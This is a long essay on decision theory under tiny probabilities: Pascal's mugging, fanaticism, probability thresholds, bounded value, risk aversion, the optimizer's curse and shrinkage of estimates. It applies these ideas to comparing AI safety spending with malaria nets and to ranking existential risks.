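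The mugger's argument gives its conclusion almost no support. He offers no evidence that he has magical powers and compensates by naming a larger reward. Pascal could resist by lowering his credence whenever the offer rises, but his credence would have to fall at least as fast as the reward grew, and expected value theory doesn't guarantee that it will. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own expected utility estimates.

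Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of the case without magic, so it can't be dismissed on that ground. The mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint in a pub, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act could affect it. Answering him requires a view on whether a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however low.

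### A chain of small trades

*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome can be better than a certainty of a very good one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

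Fanaticism is the claim that, for any guaranteed value v and any probability ε above zero, some prize V is large enough that a gamble with probability ε of winning V is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε. A fanatic can still turn down a particular gamble because its prize is too small.

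Wilkinson also defends fanaticism with an argument that does not assume expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present this argument as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent trade because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket for 10^50,000 years has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

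The argument needs two premises:

1. For any chance of any prize, a slightly lower chance of some much larger prize is better.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Repeating the first step can make the probability as low as we like, and the second premise makes the last ticket better than the first. In Wilkinson's version of the first premise, each step multiplies the probability by the same factor, such as 0.999999. Otherwise the steps could shrink so that the probability never falls below some floor, as the sequence 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on never reaches 1/2.

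Someone who rejects the second premise can accept every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But their preferences are then circular, because they would trade each ticket for the next and then want to trade the last one for the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call it timidity to reject the first premise and hold that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. They test this view with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the organisers change the prize so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems clearly better, since a win nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance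 of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%. Anyone who denies this has to say which change was not an improvement.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. He shows that a fully general opposition to fanaticism conflicts with three principles: preferences shouldn't be circular, any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal form of the rule that better outcomes make a better option. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, the anti-fanatic always chooses to improve every outcome a little over moving a little probability to an astronomically better one. A series of such choices can leave them with a gamble they consider worse than the one they started with.

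Fanaticism also has implausible implications. Consider the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore trade whatever they won for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to similar problems even without expected value theory. On weak assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

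Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a reason to distrust the feeling that the last ticket is worthless. They are also some reason to distrust the feeling that each of the devil's swaps is worth making, since that is also an intuition about probabilities and enormous numbers.

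### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat his promise as having no chance of being kept. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in 1714, and Bradley Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which argues for discounting very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake. One of his reasons, as Wilkinson reports it, is that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but people live only once and don't face enough long shots for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when people choose for themselves. In moral choices, he replies, countless people are taking gambles, and across all of them even very unlikely ones will eventually pay off.

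The proposed thresholds differ by about ten orders of magnitude. Thorstad attributes a threshold of about 1 in 100,000 to the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million to the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^-16) to Monton. He mistakenly describes Monton's paper as a defence of fanaticism. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, places Condorcet and Borel in a long tradition of treating very probable events as practically certain. It isn't obvious that a threshold for practical certainty should also apply when the unlikely event would be a catastrophe.

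Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold has a well-known technical problem. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some huge N and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but every outcome is less probable than the threshold, so a player who ignores improbable outcomes would ignore all of them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. "Ten more years of happy life" can be one likely outcome or, described in enough detail, a vast number of unlikely ones.

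Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This deals with Pruss's game. But creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Long shots slightly above the threshold would also remain as attractive as before. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise procedure for discounting either has fanatical implications of its own or produces circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with context.

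A charitable gift may fall below the threshold when judged alone, but not when judged as part of all donors' combined spending. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound gives $1 billion of AI safety spending a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1,000 gift has a 1 in 100 billion chance.

| Threshold | Pascal's mugger (10^-16) | $1,000 for AI safety (10^-11) | $1 billion for AI safety (10^-5) |
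|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, about 10^-5 | Ignore | Ignore | Borderline |
| Borel, 10^-6 | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Monton, 5 × 10^-16 | Ignore | Count | Count |

Under Borel's threshold, each of a million donors giving $1,000 should ignore the good their gift might do, but a single funder giving $1 billion should not. It seems more sensible to consider the gifts together, at least when each adds its own chance of success.

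If a million people gave Pascal's mugger their wallets, the chance that he had magical powers would still be 1 in 10 quadrillion, because they would all be right or all be wrong together. In AI safety, more money makes it more likely that someone will find a way to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't make it more likely that AI was dangerous in the first place. The donors' joint chance of success therefore can't be higher than the credence in the assumptions they all share.

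Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a related distinction between low objective chances, such as a lottery ticket's, and low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. It argues that the case for rounding down is better for the second kind, which includes uncertainty about the mugger's powers and much of the uncertainty about AI. But rounding down would remove AI risk from consideration only for someone whose credence in it was already minute, and Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for the probability of a catastrophe this century is 0.1%.

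### Bounded value and aversion to risk

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Suppose that saving N lives achieves N/(N + 10 billion) of the greatest possible value. A billion dollars' worth of nets would save 250,000 lives, which is 0.000025 of the maximum. A 1 in 100,000 chance of securing 10^24 future lives is worth 0.00001, so nets come first. But if the formula has 1 trillion in place of 10 billion, AI comes first by a factor of 40. The ranking depends on how quickly value approaches the ceiling, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

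A ceiling on value also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe would already be close to the maximum. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have almost no value. Wilkinson made a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt and later defended it against other philosophers' criticisms in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

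A ceiling on value can matter even when no probability is small. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a coin toss decides between a very long happy life and an hour of misery. If 10^10 happy years is close enough to the ceiling, raising the prize to 10^80 years isn't worth adding one second to the hour of misery.

Risk aversion alone doesn't block fanaticism. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person values each extra unit of good less than the one before. A big enough prize can still outweigh any low probability unless utility has a ceiling, and a ceiling brings back the problems above. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* instead changes the weight given to probabilities. A chance p of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is worth R(p) times the prize's utility, where R(p) is less than p for a cautious person. If R(p) is above zero and utility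 has no ceiling, some prize is still large enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the charge of fanaticism by comparing the probabilities involved with everyday risks. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or seat belt. By their figures, society's chance of averting an AI catastrophe by spending $1 billion is at least ten times higher.

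*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that seat belts and helmets aren't fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge benefit. Wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice. The risk also adds up over time. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years faces a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. The comparison still shows that a 1 in 1 million chance of something important isn't too small to think about, which is enough to distinguish AI risk from the mugger's promise.

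Thorstad accepts that this reply may work when the only uncertainty is ordinary empirical uncertainty. But the largest payoffs also depend on the time of perils hypothesis and on contested claims about ethics and decision theory. If the probability starts at 1 in 100,000, one further claim with a credence of 1% lowers it to 1 in 10 million, below Borel's threshold. Six independent claims of that kind lower it below Monton's. Considering all the donors together doesn't raise it again, because they all rely on the same claims.

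These doubts apply to the astronomical future but not to the catastrophe itself. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would remove the very long futures from the calculation but leave the present population. For people alive today, the expected benefits of AI safety and bed nets were within about a factor of three of each other. Opponents of fanaticism can therefore reject the astronomical estimates without dismissing AI risk.

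It is also unclear whether philosophical doubts should be multiplied in with the others. A 10% credence that fanaticism is correct differs from a 10% chance that an event will occur. Beckstead and Thomas show that treating the two alike, by weighing rival theories by expected utility, can force anyone with even a tiny credence in fanaticism to act like a fanatic, because its stakes far exceed those of every other theory. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that conclusion. Someone who doesn't will need another way of acting under moral uncertainty, which may not involve multiplying by the credence.

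### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

Risk aversion can change which cause comes first even where it doesn't rule out fanaticism. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Buchak's theory to argue that cautious people may have reason to hasten extinction. He imagines two charities, a Happy Future Fund that works for a long and happy future and a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. A donation to either very slightly changes the probabilities of four futures. The values below are in years of extremely happy life, and the changes in probability are in units of 1 in 10 billion.

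| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 1 million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | about 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 1 billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund raises the chance of misery because efforts to make the future long and happy may only make it long. Pettigrew adds that research on AI safety or nuclear safety might show malicious people how to cause harm.

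By expected value, the donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 2 billion happy years and the donation to the Quiet End Foundation is slightly harmful. Pettigrew then applies the risk function R(x) = x^1.5, under which an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species or none is worth as much as seeing about 35 for certain. With this function, donating to the Quiet End Foundation is about 3 billion units better than doing nothing, and donating to the Happy Future Fund is about 1.5 billion units worse.

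The order reverses because the risk function gives much more weight to the worst outcome than to the best. It multiplies a small added chance of the long miserable future by 1.5, and the same added chance of the long happy future by only 0.0015. On Pettigrew's other figures, this donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund only if it raised the chance of the happy future over 1,000 times as much as the chance of the miserable one. He assumes a ratio of three. The argument depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured, and it doesn't apply to AI safety work that makes a miserable future less likely.

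Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk should act cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines a climber leading a roped party of eight, five of whom would accept the danger of going on. He thinks she should turn back for the sake of the other three. Most people are averse to risk, so he concludes that every donor may have reason to choose the Quiet End Foundation. He hopes the argument is mistaken, though he can't say where. He considers the reply that art and knowledge add value to a good future without a matching loss in a bad one, but finds it a little ad hoc.

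According to Pettigrew, Buchak herself used the theory to reach a different conclusion. She argued that preventing extinction should come first, improving the health of people alive now second, and raising the chance of a wonderful future third. Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so it favours preventing extinction if extinction is among them, but can count against doing so if miserable survival is worse.

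Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a series of reports on alternatives to expected value, distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. People averse to bad outcomes lean towards reducing existential risk and towards helping insects, whose suffering would be enormous if they can feel. They are less drawn to very small chances of large gains. People averse to making no difference, or to making things worse, lean towards helping humans over shrimps and existing people over merely possible ones. People averse to ambiguous probabilities are less inclined to support any project whose estimated value changes a lot depending on which plausible probabilities are used.

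Pettigrew's risk function can illustrate the second kind of aversion if a funder applies it to the difference the billion dollars makes. The 1 in 100,000 chance of success then has a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The comparison treats the 250,000 lives saved by nets as certain.

| Lives at stake in an AI catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Risk-weighted lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (present people only) | 80,000 | 250 |
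| 50 billion (risk stays at 20% per century) | 500,000 | 1,600 |
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate) | 1 billion | 3.2 million |
| 10^24 (their main estimate) | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^16 |

In the second row, this degree of caution moves nets from second place to first, where they lead by a factor of over 150. It doesn't change the order in the last two rows, because the number of future lives is still large enough to make up for the lower weight.

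But if donors care about the difference they each make, splitting a grant among them can oddly make it worth less, even though the same money pays for the same work. Suppose a million people each give $1,000 instead of one funder giving $1 billion. Each donor's chance of success is a million times smaller, but the weight given to that chance is a billion times smaller, so the gifts together are worth a thousandth as much as the single grant.

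Rethink Priorities also compared the causes by counting only effects on the next few generations. Plausible efforts to reduce existential risk then had an expected value similar to that of work for animals, and were probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work. Under some of the risk-averse rules, the riskiest projects with the highest expected value probably no longer ranked first.

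## Why rankings tend to overrate speculative causes

Even someone willing to multiply any probability by any stakes has reason to doubt the cause that ranks first. It may rank first because it is the best, or because someone overestimated it. The second explanation becomes more likely as the estimates become less reliable, so speculative causes are the most likely to be overrated.

### The optimizer's curse

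*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect a value of 0.85 on average and get zero. With 30 worthless options, the average disappointment would be about 2, and with 100, about 2.5.

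The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the chooser then tends to pick the best one. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they had first thought. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

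The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, which is different from choosing badly. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But if some estimates have much larger errors than others, most of the extreme values will come from the unreliable ones, and correcting for this can change the ranking.

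### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The usual correction is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards a prior, moving less reliable estimates further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied it to charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts with a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one seems the safer choice. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would score the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

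Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. Suppose an estimate x has an error with standard deviation s, and the prior has mean m and standard deviation t. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best guess after seeing the estimate is

posterior mean = (x/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

When s equals t, the answer lies halfway between the estimate and the prior. When s is three times t, the estimate gets a tenth of the weight.

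Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. If the prior for an act's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mugger's offer has an estimated value of X with an error of X, the formula gives the offer an expected value of X/(X² + 1). An offer estimated at 10 is then worth about 0.1 and one estimated at 1,000 about 0.001, so the larger offer is less attractive.

Toby Ord, commenting under the post, agreed that raw estimates need shrinking but thought a normal prior was wrong for the mugger's case, because it makes huge values so improbable that it practically rules out the mugger's claim from the start. Ord also pointed out that shrinkage is a way of calculating expected value correctly, so it is not a reason to stop maximising expected value.

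In *error adjusted expected value* (2011), Chappell welcomed Karnofsky's adjustment, which he took to mean that highly uncertain estimates should barely move people from their priors. He now warns against basing plans only on the most likely model. The two positions are compatible if the prior allows for very high stakes.

### A worked example in powers of ten

Causes differ by multiples more than by fixed amounts, so the formula fits them better on a scale of powers of ten. On this scale, the typical cause scores 0, a cause that does ten times as much good per dollar scores 1, and one that does a hundred times as much scores 2. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of causes lie between a tenth of the typical value and ten times it.

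A grounded cause has an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.3, which is a factor of two. A speculative cause has an estimate of 4 with an error of 3, which is a factor of a thousand. The formula gives the grounded cause a posterior mean of 0.92 and the speculative cause 0.4. When converted back into multiples of the typical cause, these posterior means become medians, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below them.

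| | Grounded cause | Speculative cause |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at face value | 10 | 10,000 |
| Median after shrinkage | about 8 | about 2.5 |
| Expected value after shrinkage | about 10 | about 27 |

The grounded cause has the higher median value and a 70% chance of being the better cause, but the speculative cause has the higher expected value. About 70% of that expected value comes from a roughly 5% chance that the speculative cause is more than 100 times as good as the typical cause. The grounded cause has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that good, because evidence has narrowed the range of plausible values for it.

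Shrinkage therefore cuts the speculative cause's lead from 1,000 to less than 3, but doesn't remove it for someone who maximises expected value. Much of the remaining lead comes from the prior. In this example, a cause that nobody has examined has an expected value of about 14, more than the grounded cause's 10, because it might turn out to be extraordinary.

Karnofsky (2014) ran into the same difficulty in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He added a note explaining that he works with medians because distributions with very long tails give unrealistically high means. He thinks his general points also hold for means, but says he hasn't built an example with a long tail and a sensible mean. A funder who finds 14 absurd for an unexamined cause should choose a prior with a shorter upper tail, which will also reduce the speculative cause's 27. Switching to medians would hide the problem,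 since the median doesn't reflect how large the rare successes are.

Nobody knows the right prior for a charity. Karnofsky asks whether the estimate for a deworming charity should shrink towards the average for deworming charities, for health charities or for everything people do to help others. The prior's spread matters as much as its average. David Barry, another commenter under GiveWell's post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. The typical charity then saves a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span a factor of ten.

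GiveWell makes a simpler correction for deworming. The estimated benefit is mostly higher income later in life, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one randomised trial in Kenya. GiveWell therefore multiplies the estimate by about 0.13, which it calls a *replicability adjustment*. An estimate with no trial behind it presumably needs an even larger cut.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

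Karnofsky doubts that anyone can put reliable numbers on these corrections. His 2014 GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* describes two ways of making a decision. *Sequence thinking* means combining a best guess on each question into a single model and accepting its conclusion. *Cluster thinking* means considering the decision from several separate perspectives and limiting the weight given to any uncertain one.

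He compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces both estimates to account for weaknesses. He cuts the vaccination estimate by 50% for weak evidence and then by another 50% for doubts about the organisation, which divides it by 4. Successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% divide the space charity's estimate by 8,000. The space charity can still rank higher if a future in space is valuable enough.

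The cluster thinker, using the same facts, counts the huge estimate for space colonisation in that charity's favour but gives it little weight, because further work could easily overturn it. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities are more reliable and all favour vaccination, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccination. Karnofsky says a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty should get no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

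One of Karnofsky's reasons is that a single wrong estimate can make the result of a long calculation badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson defended having one's body frozen for later revival with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. The probability that all ten are true is then between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them should have been given a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total would be at most about 1 in 750,000. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models and don't let an outlier dominate. In such a system, a component that differed from the others by a factor of 10 billion would probably contain a coding error.

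The cap on uncertain perspectives somewhat resembles the ceiling on value that some philosophers use to avoid fanaticism, but it depends on the quality of the argument instead of the amount of value at stake. Karnofsky would gladly pay $1 for a well-established 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he wouldn't give $1 to a stranger who merely claimed to be able to save them. In his formal version, he treats each perspective as a model and asks how far its answer might move if someone improved it. In the simplest case, he then averages the answers using the same weights as in the shrinkage formula, so a model whose answer could move a long way has almost no influence.

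Cluster thinking can count the same evidence twice if expert opinion and the record of similar charities both rest on it, so the result depends on how one counts perspectives. A cap also leads to a large error when the extreme claim is true, since a cause that is 100,000 times better gets the same attention as one that is ten times better.

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even though he prefers cluster thinking for final decisions. Sequence thinking exposes its assumptions to criticism and can reach conclusions that conventional wisdom would block. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including longtermists' views on which global catastrophes to worry about. They had seemed to him like naive chains of logic, but he later decided they were better researched than he had realised.

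### A simulation of ranked threats

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to measure how badly the curse affects existential risks. His simulation has three steps:

1. Draw the true probability of extinction from each of 100 threats. The draws follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so a tenth as many threats exceed any given level as exceed a level ten times lower.
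2. Multiply each probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. About 68% of the estimates then fall within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the truth.

Across several thousand runs, the estimated probability of the top threat was too high by a median factor of 60,000. In one run, the estimate was 6.64% and the true probability was 0.00002%.

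He chose a power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3. He estimated the size of the errors from the spread of answers in expert surveys. He could not check either choice against real extinctions, so he varied both.

| Change to the default settings | Effect on the median overestimate |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | Falls to about 1,000 |
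| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | Rises to about 1 million |
| Errors one order of magnitude larger or smaller | Rises or falls about 100-fold |
| Exponent of 4 | Little change |
| Exponent of 1.5 with errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | Falls, but stays above 100 |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | Falls to roughly 10 or more |

The overestimate disappeared only when he combined few threats, small errors, a much flatter power law and a strong bias towards low estimates.

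In another test, titotal made 50 of the threats grounded and 50 speculative, with errors of one and two orders of magnitude respectively. The two groups were equally dangerous on average. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. The grounded estimates were accurate enough that the top grounded threat was worse than most, while the top speculative threat was close to a random draw.

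### The mean risk behind a 1% estimate

An expected value calculation uses the mean true risk, which in this model is much higher than the median. Dividing the top estimate by the median overestimate of 60,000 would therefore give too low a figure.

A threat estimated at 1% could have a true risk anywhere from 1 in 10 million upwards. Each possible level should be weighted by how common threats at that level are and how likely an error large enough to produce the 1% estimate is. titotal doesn't do this calculation, but his defaults imply a median true risk of about 1 in 2.9 million and a mean of about 1 in 85,000. Expected value depends on the mean, so the estimate should be cut about 850-fold, not the 29,000-fold that the median would suggest. Nearly two-thirds of the mean comes from a roughly 1 in 900 chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000.

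The same calculation gives very different results under other settings. None of these figures come from titotal, and they all depend on the assumption that no true risk exceeds 100%.

| Settings | Median true risk behind a 1% estimate | Mean true risk |
|---|---|---|
| titotal's defaults | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 85,000 |
| Exponent of 3 | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Exponent of 1.5 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 600 |
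| Errors of one order of magnitude | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Minimum true risk of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5 raises the mean about 140-fold. The exponent controls how often very dangerous threats occur, and there are no data on extinctions from which to estimate it. The power laws that titotal cites describe variation within one kind of danger, such as small and large earthquakes, but a ranking of causes compares different kinds of danger. He acknowledges this and says the power law is where his argument is most likely to fail.

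Which threat ranks first can also depend on the exponent. titotal notes that Ord rated AI about 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war (about 1 in 10 versus 1 in 1,000), and suggests that someone who finds the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war first. If the AI estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude and the nuclear estimate an error of one, titotal's default power law gives mean risks of about 1 in 32,000 for AI and 1 in 14,000 for nuclear war. An exponent of 1.5 puts AI first again, with mean risks of about 1 in 210 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

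A correction this large would also change the comparison between AI safety and malaria nets. If Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe were a raw estimate, titotal's defaults would cut it to about 1 in 200,000. Their billion-dollar AI safety grant would then save about 400 present lives in expectation, far fewer than the nets' 250,000. If 10^14 future lives were at stake, it would still save about 5 million, 20 times as many as the nets. But Greaves and MacAskill meant 0.1% as a lower bound, so it may already include part of the correction.

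### Objections to the simulation

Several readers thought that titotal had built his conclusion into his assumptions. dan.pandori pointed out that in the example run the true risks mostly lay within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude. In reply, titotal ran the model with an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run the most dangerous threat was 10 million times as dangerous as the least, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

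Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model almost rules out high-probability threats. On the default settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more is about 1 in 1,000. titotal set the scale so that the simulated estimates would resemble a published list such as Ord's. A world with more dangerous threats and smaller errors could produce a similar list, so the resemblance doesn't show that the errors are large.

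titotal expects some readers to find it strange to cut an estimate without learning anything new about the threat. He answers that its position at the top is itself information. A company that wins an auction has learned that everyone else valued the item less, and sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. The comparison is sound, but the size of the cut still depends on a prior, and one commenter doubted that any single prior covers both health programmes and existential risks. Someone who thinks the two are drastically different has little reason to shrink an estimate for one towards the average of the other.

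The model also treats each estimate as the work of one person. Taking the geometric mean of four independent estimates would halve the error, from two orders of magnitude to one. If the combined estimate were 1%, the mean true risk would then be about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 85,000. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all four people share. Errors that affect every threat alike matter less, because they raise or lower the whole list together, so one threat is less likely to move ahead by luck. titotal thinks that correlations of all kinds would probably reduce the curse overall.

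The independence of AI risk estimates depends on how people arrived at them. Each run of the simulation usually produces a different winner, whereas real lists keep putting AI, nuclear war and pandemics near the top. titotal attributes this consistency to a close-knit community in which early overestimates influenced later ones. He argues that even people who have only ever estimated AI risk chose it because others had ranked it highly, and that they may share the beliefs behind the original error. Jack_S doubts this explanation because such a wide range of people now worry about AI, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a number of Chinese academics. He thinks the arguments persuaded many of them. That would make their estimates more independent only if they also checked those arguments for flaws themselves.

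Top-ranked threats also attract more scrutiny, which should expose large errors. titotal replies that scrutiny works in science because experiments can show which theory is wrong, but no experiment directly tests a probability of extinction. He cites a forecasting tournament in which participants barely converged after long debate, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. If an estimate is 50,000 times too high and discussion reduces it 100-fold, it is still 500 times too high. Scrutiny can still test individual steps in an argument, and refuting one step may lower an estimate by far more than 100-fold.

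titotal doesn't conclude that people should ignore these threats, since a disaster can be worth preventing without killing everyone. He does conclude that it is "straight up crazy" to put all effort into a single existential risk. That doesn't follow from the curse alone. MaxReith and another commenter, simon, pointed out that when all the errors are alike, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though it is probably overrated. A funder then needs some further reason to spread the money, such as diminishing returns.

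### Why worry persists where analysis is hardest

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicts the same pattern as titotal without assuming that anyone has made a mistake. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he imagines hearing about several possible threats and giving each a chance of around 10% of being a major risk. Understanding any one of them clearly would then have a 90% chance of being reassuring. People gain that understanding of the threats that are easy to study and become less worried about most of them. Their credence in the others stays near 10%, so the threats that are hardest to analyse rank highest.

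Garfinkel's example of a threat that became clearer is overpopulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that population growth would soon lead to catastrophe. Garfinkel thinks that someone who first heard the argument then, and saw how many experts believed it, could reasonably have given it about a 10% chance of being right. Later evidence showed that overpopulation wasn't a major risk. Climate change is also comparatively easy to study, because there are tested models and records of past temperature changes. There is much less to test in the case of AI risk, so even if the danger is small, it is hard to see how anyone could become confident of that.

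Garfinkel uses slot machines to show that focusing on the unclear risk can be rational. Each of two machines has a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never paying out, and the player can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer to find out which kind it is, but the second has no markings. The player will most likely learn that the first machine never pays out, and will still think the second has a 10% chance of paying out. The right choice is then to keep pulling the second machine's lever, although this will probably turn out to have been a waste of time.

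One reader of the post thought 10% was too high a starting credence. He expected to drop to 1% or less on about 99% of the threats that first struck him as possibly huge, and to become certain of doom on the rest, which implies a starting credence of at most 2%. Garfinkel answered that he reserves 10% for the few most plausible threats, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. Another reader objected that a player with enough machines would eventually find one that demonstrably pays and could ignore the unmarked ones. Garfinkel agreed, saying his argument requires the list of initially plausible threats to be short.

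Garfinkel and titotal disagree about whether published risk estimates already take into account how often frightening ideas turn out to be harmless. If a researcher's 10% does, shrinking it would count the same doubt twice, but if it comes straight from an argument that seemed convincing, it still needs shrinking. titotal looked for published estimates that had been marked down for lack of evidence, as GiveWell marks down its estimate for deworming, and found none. He accepts that some people may do this informally, for instance by cutting a first guess of 20% to 5% out of modesty, but doubts that they would cut it by the right amount.

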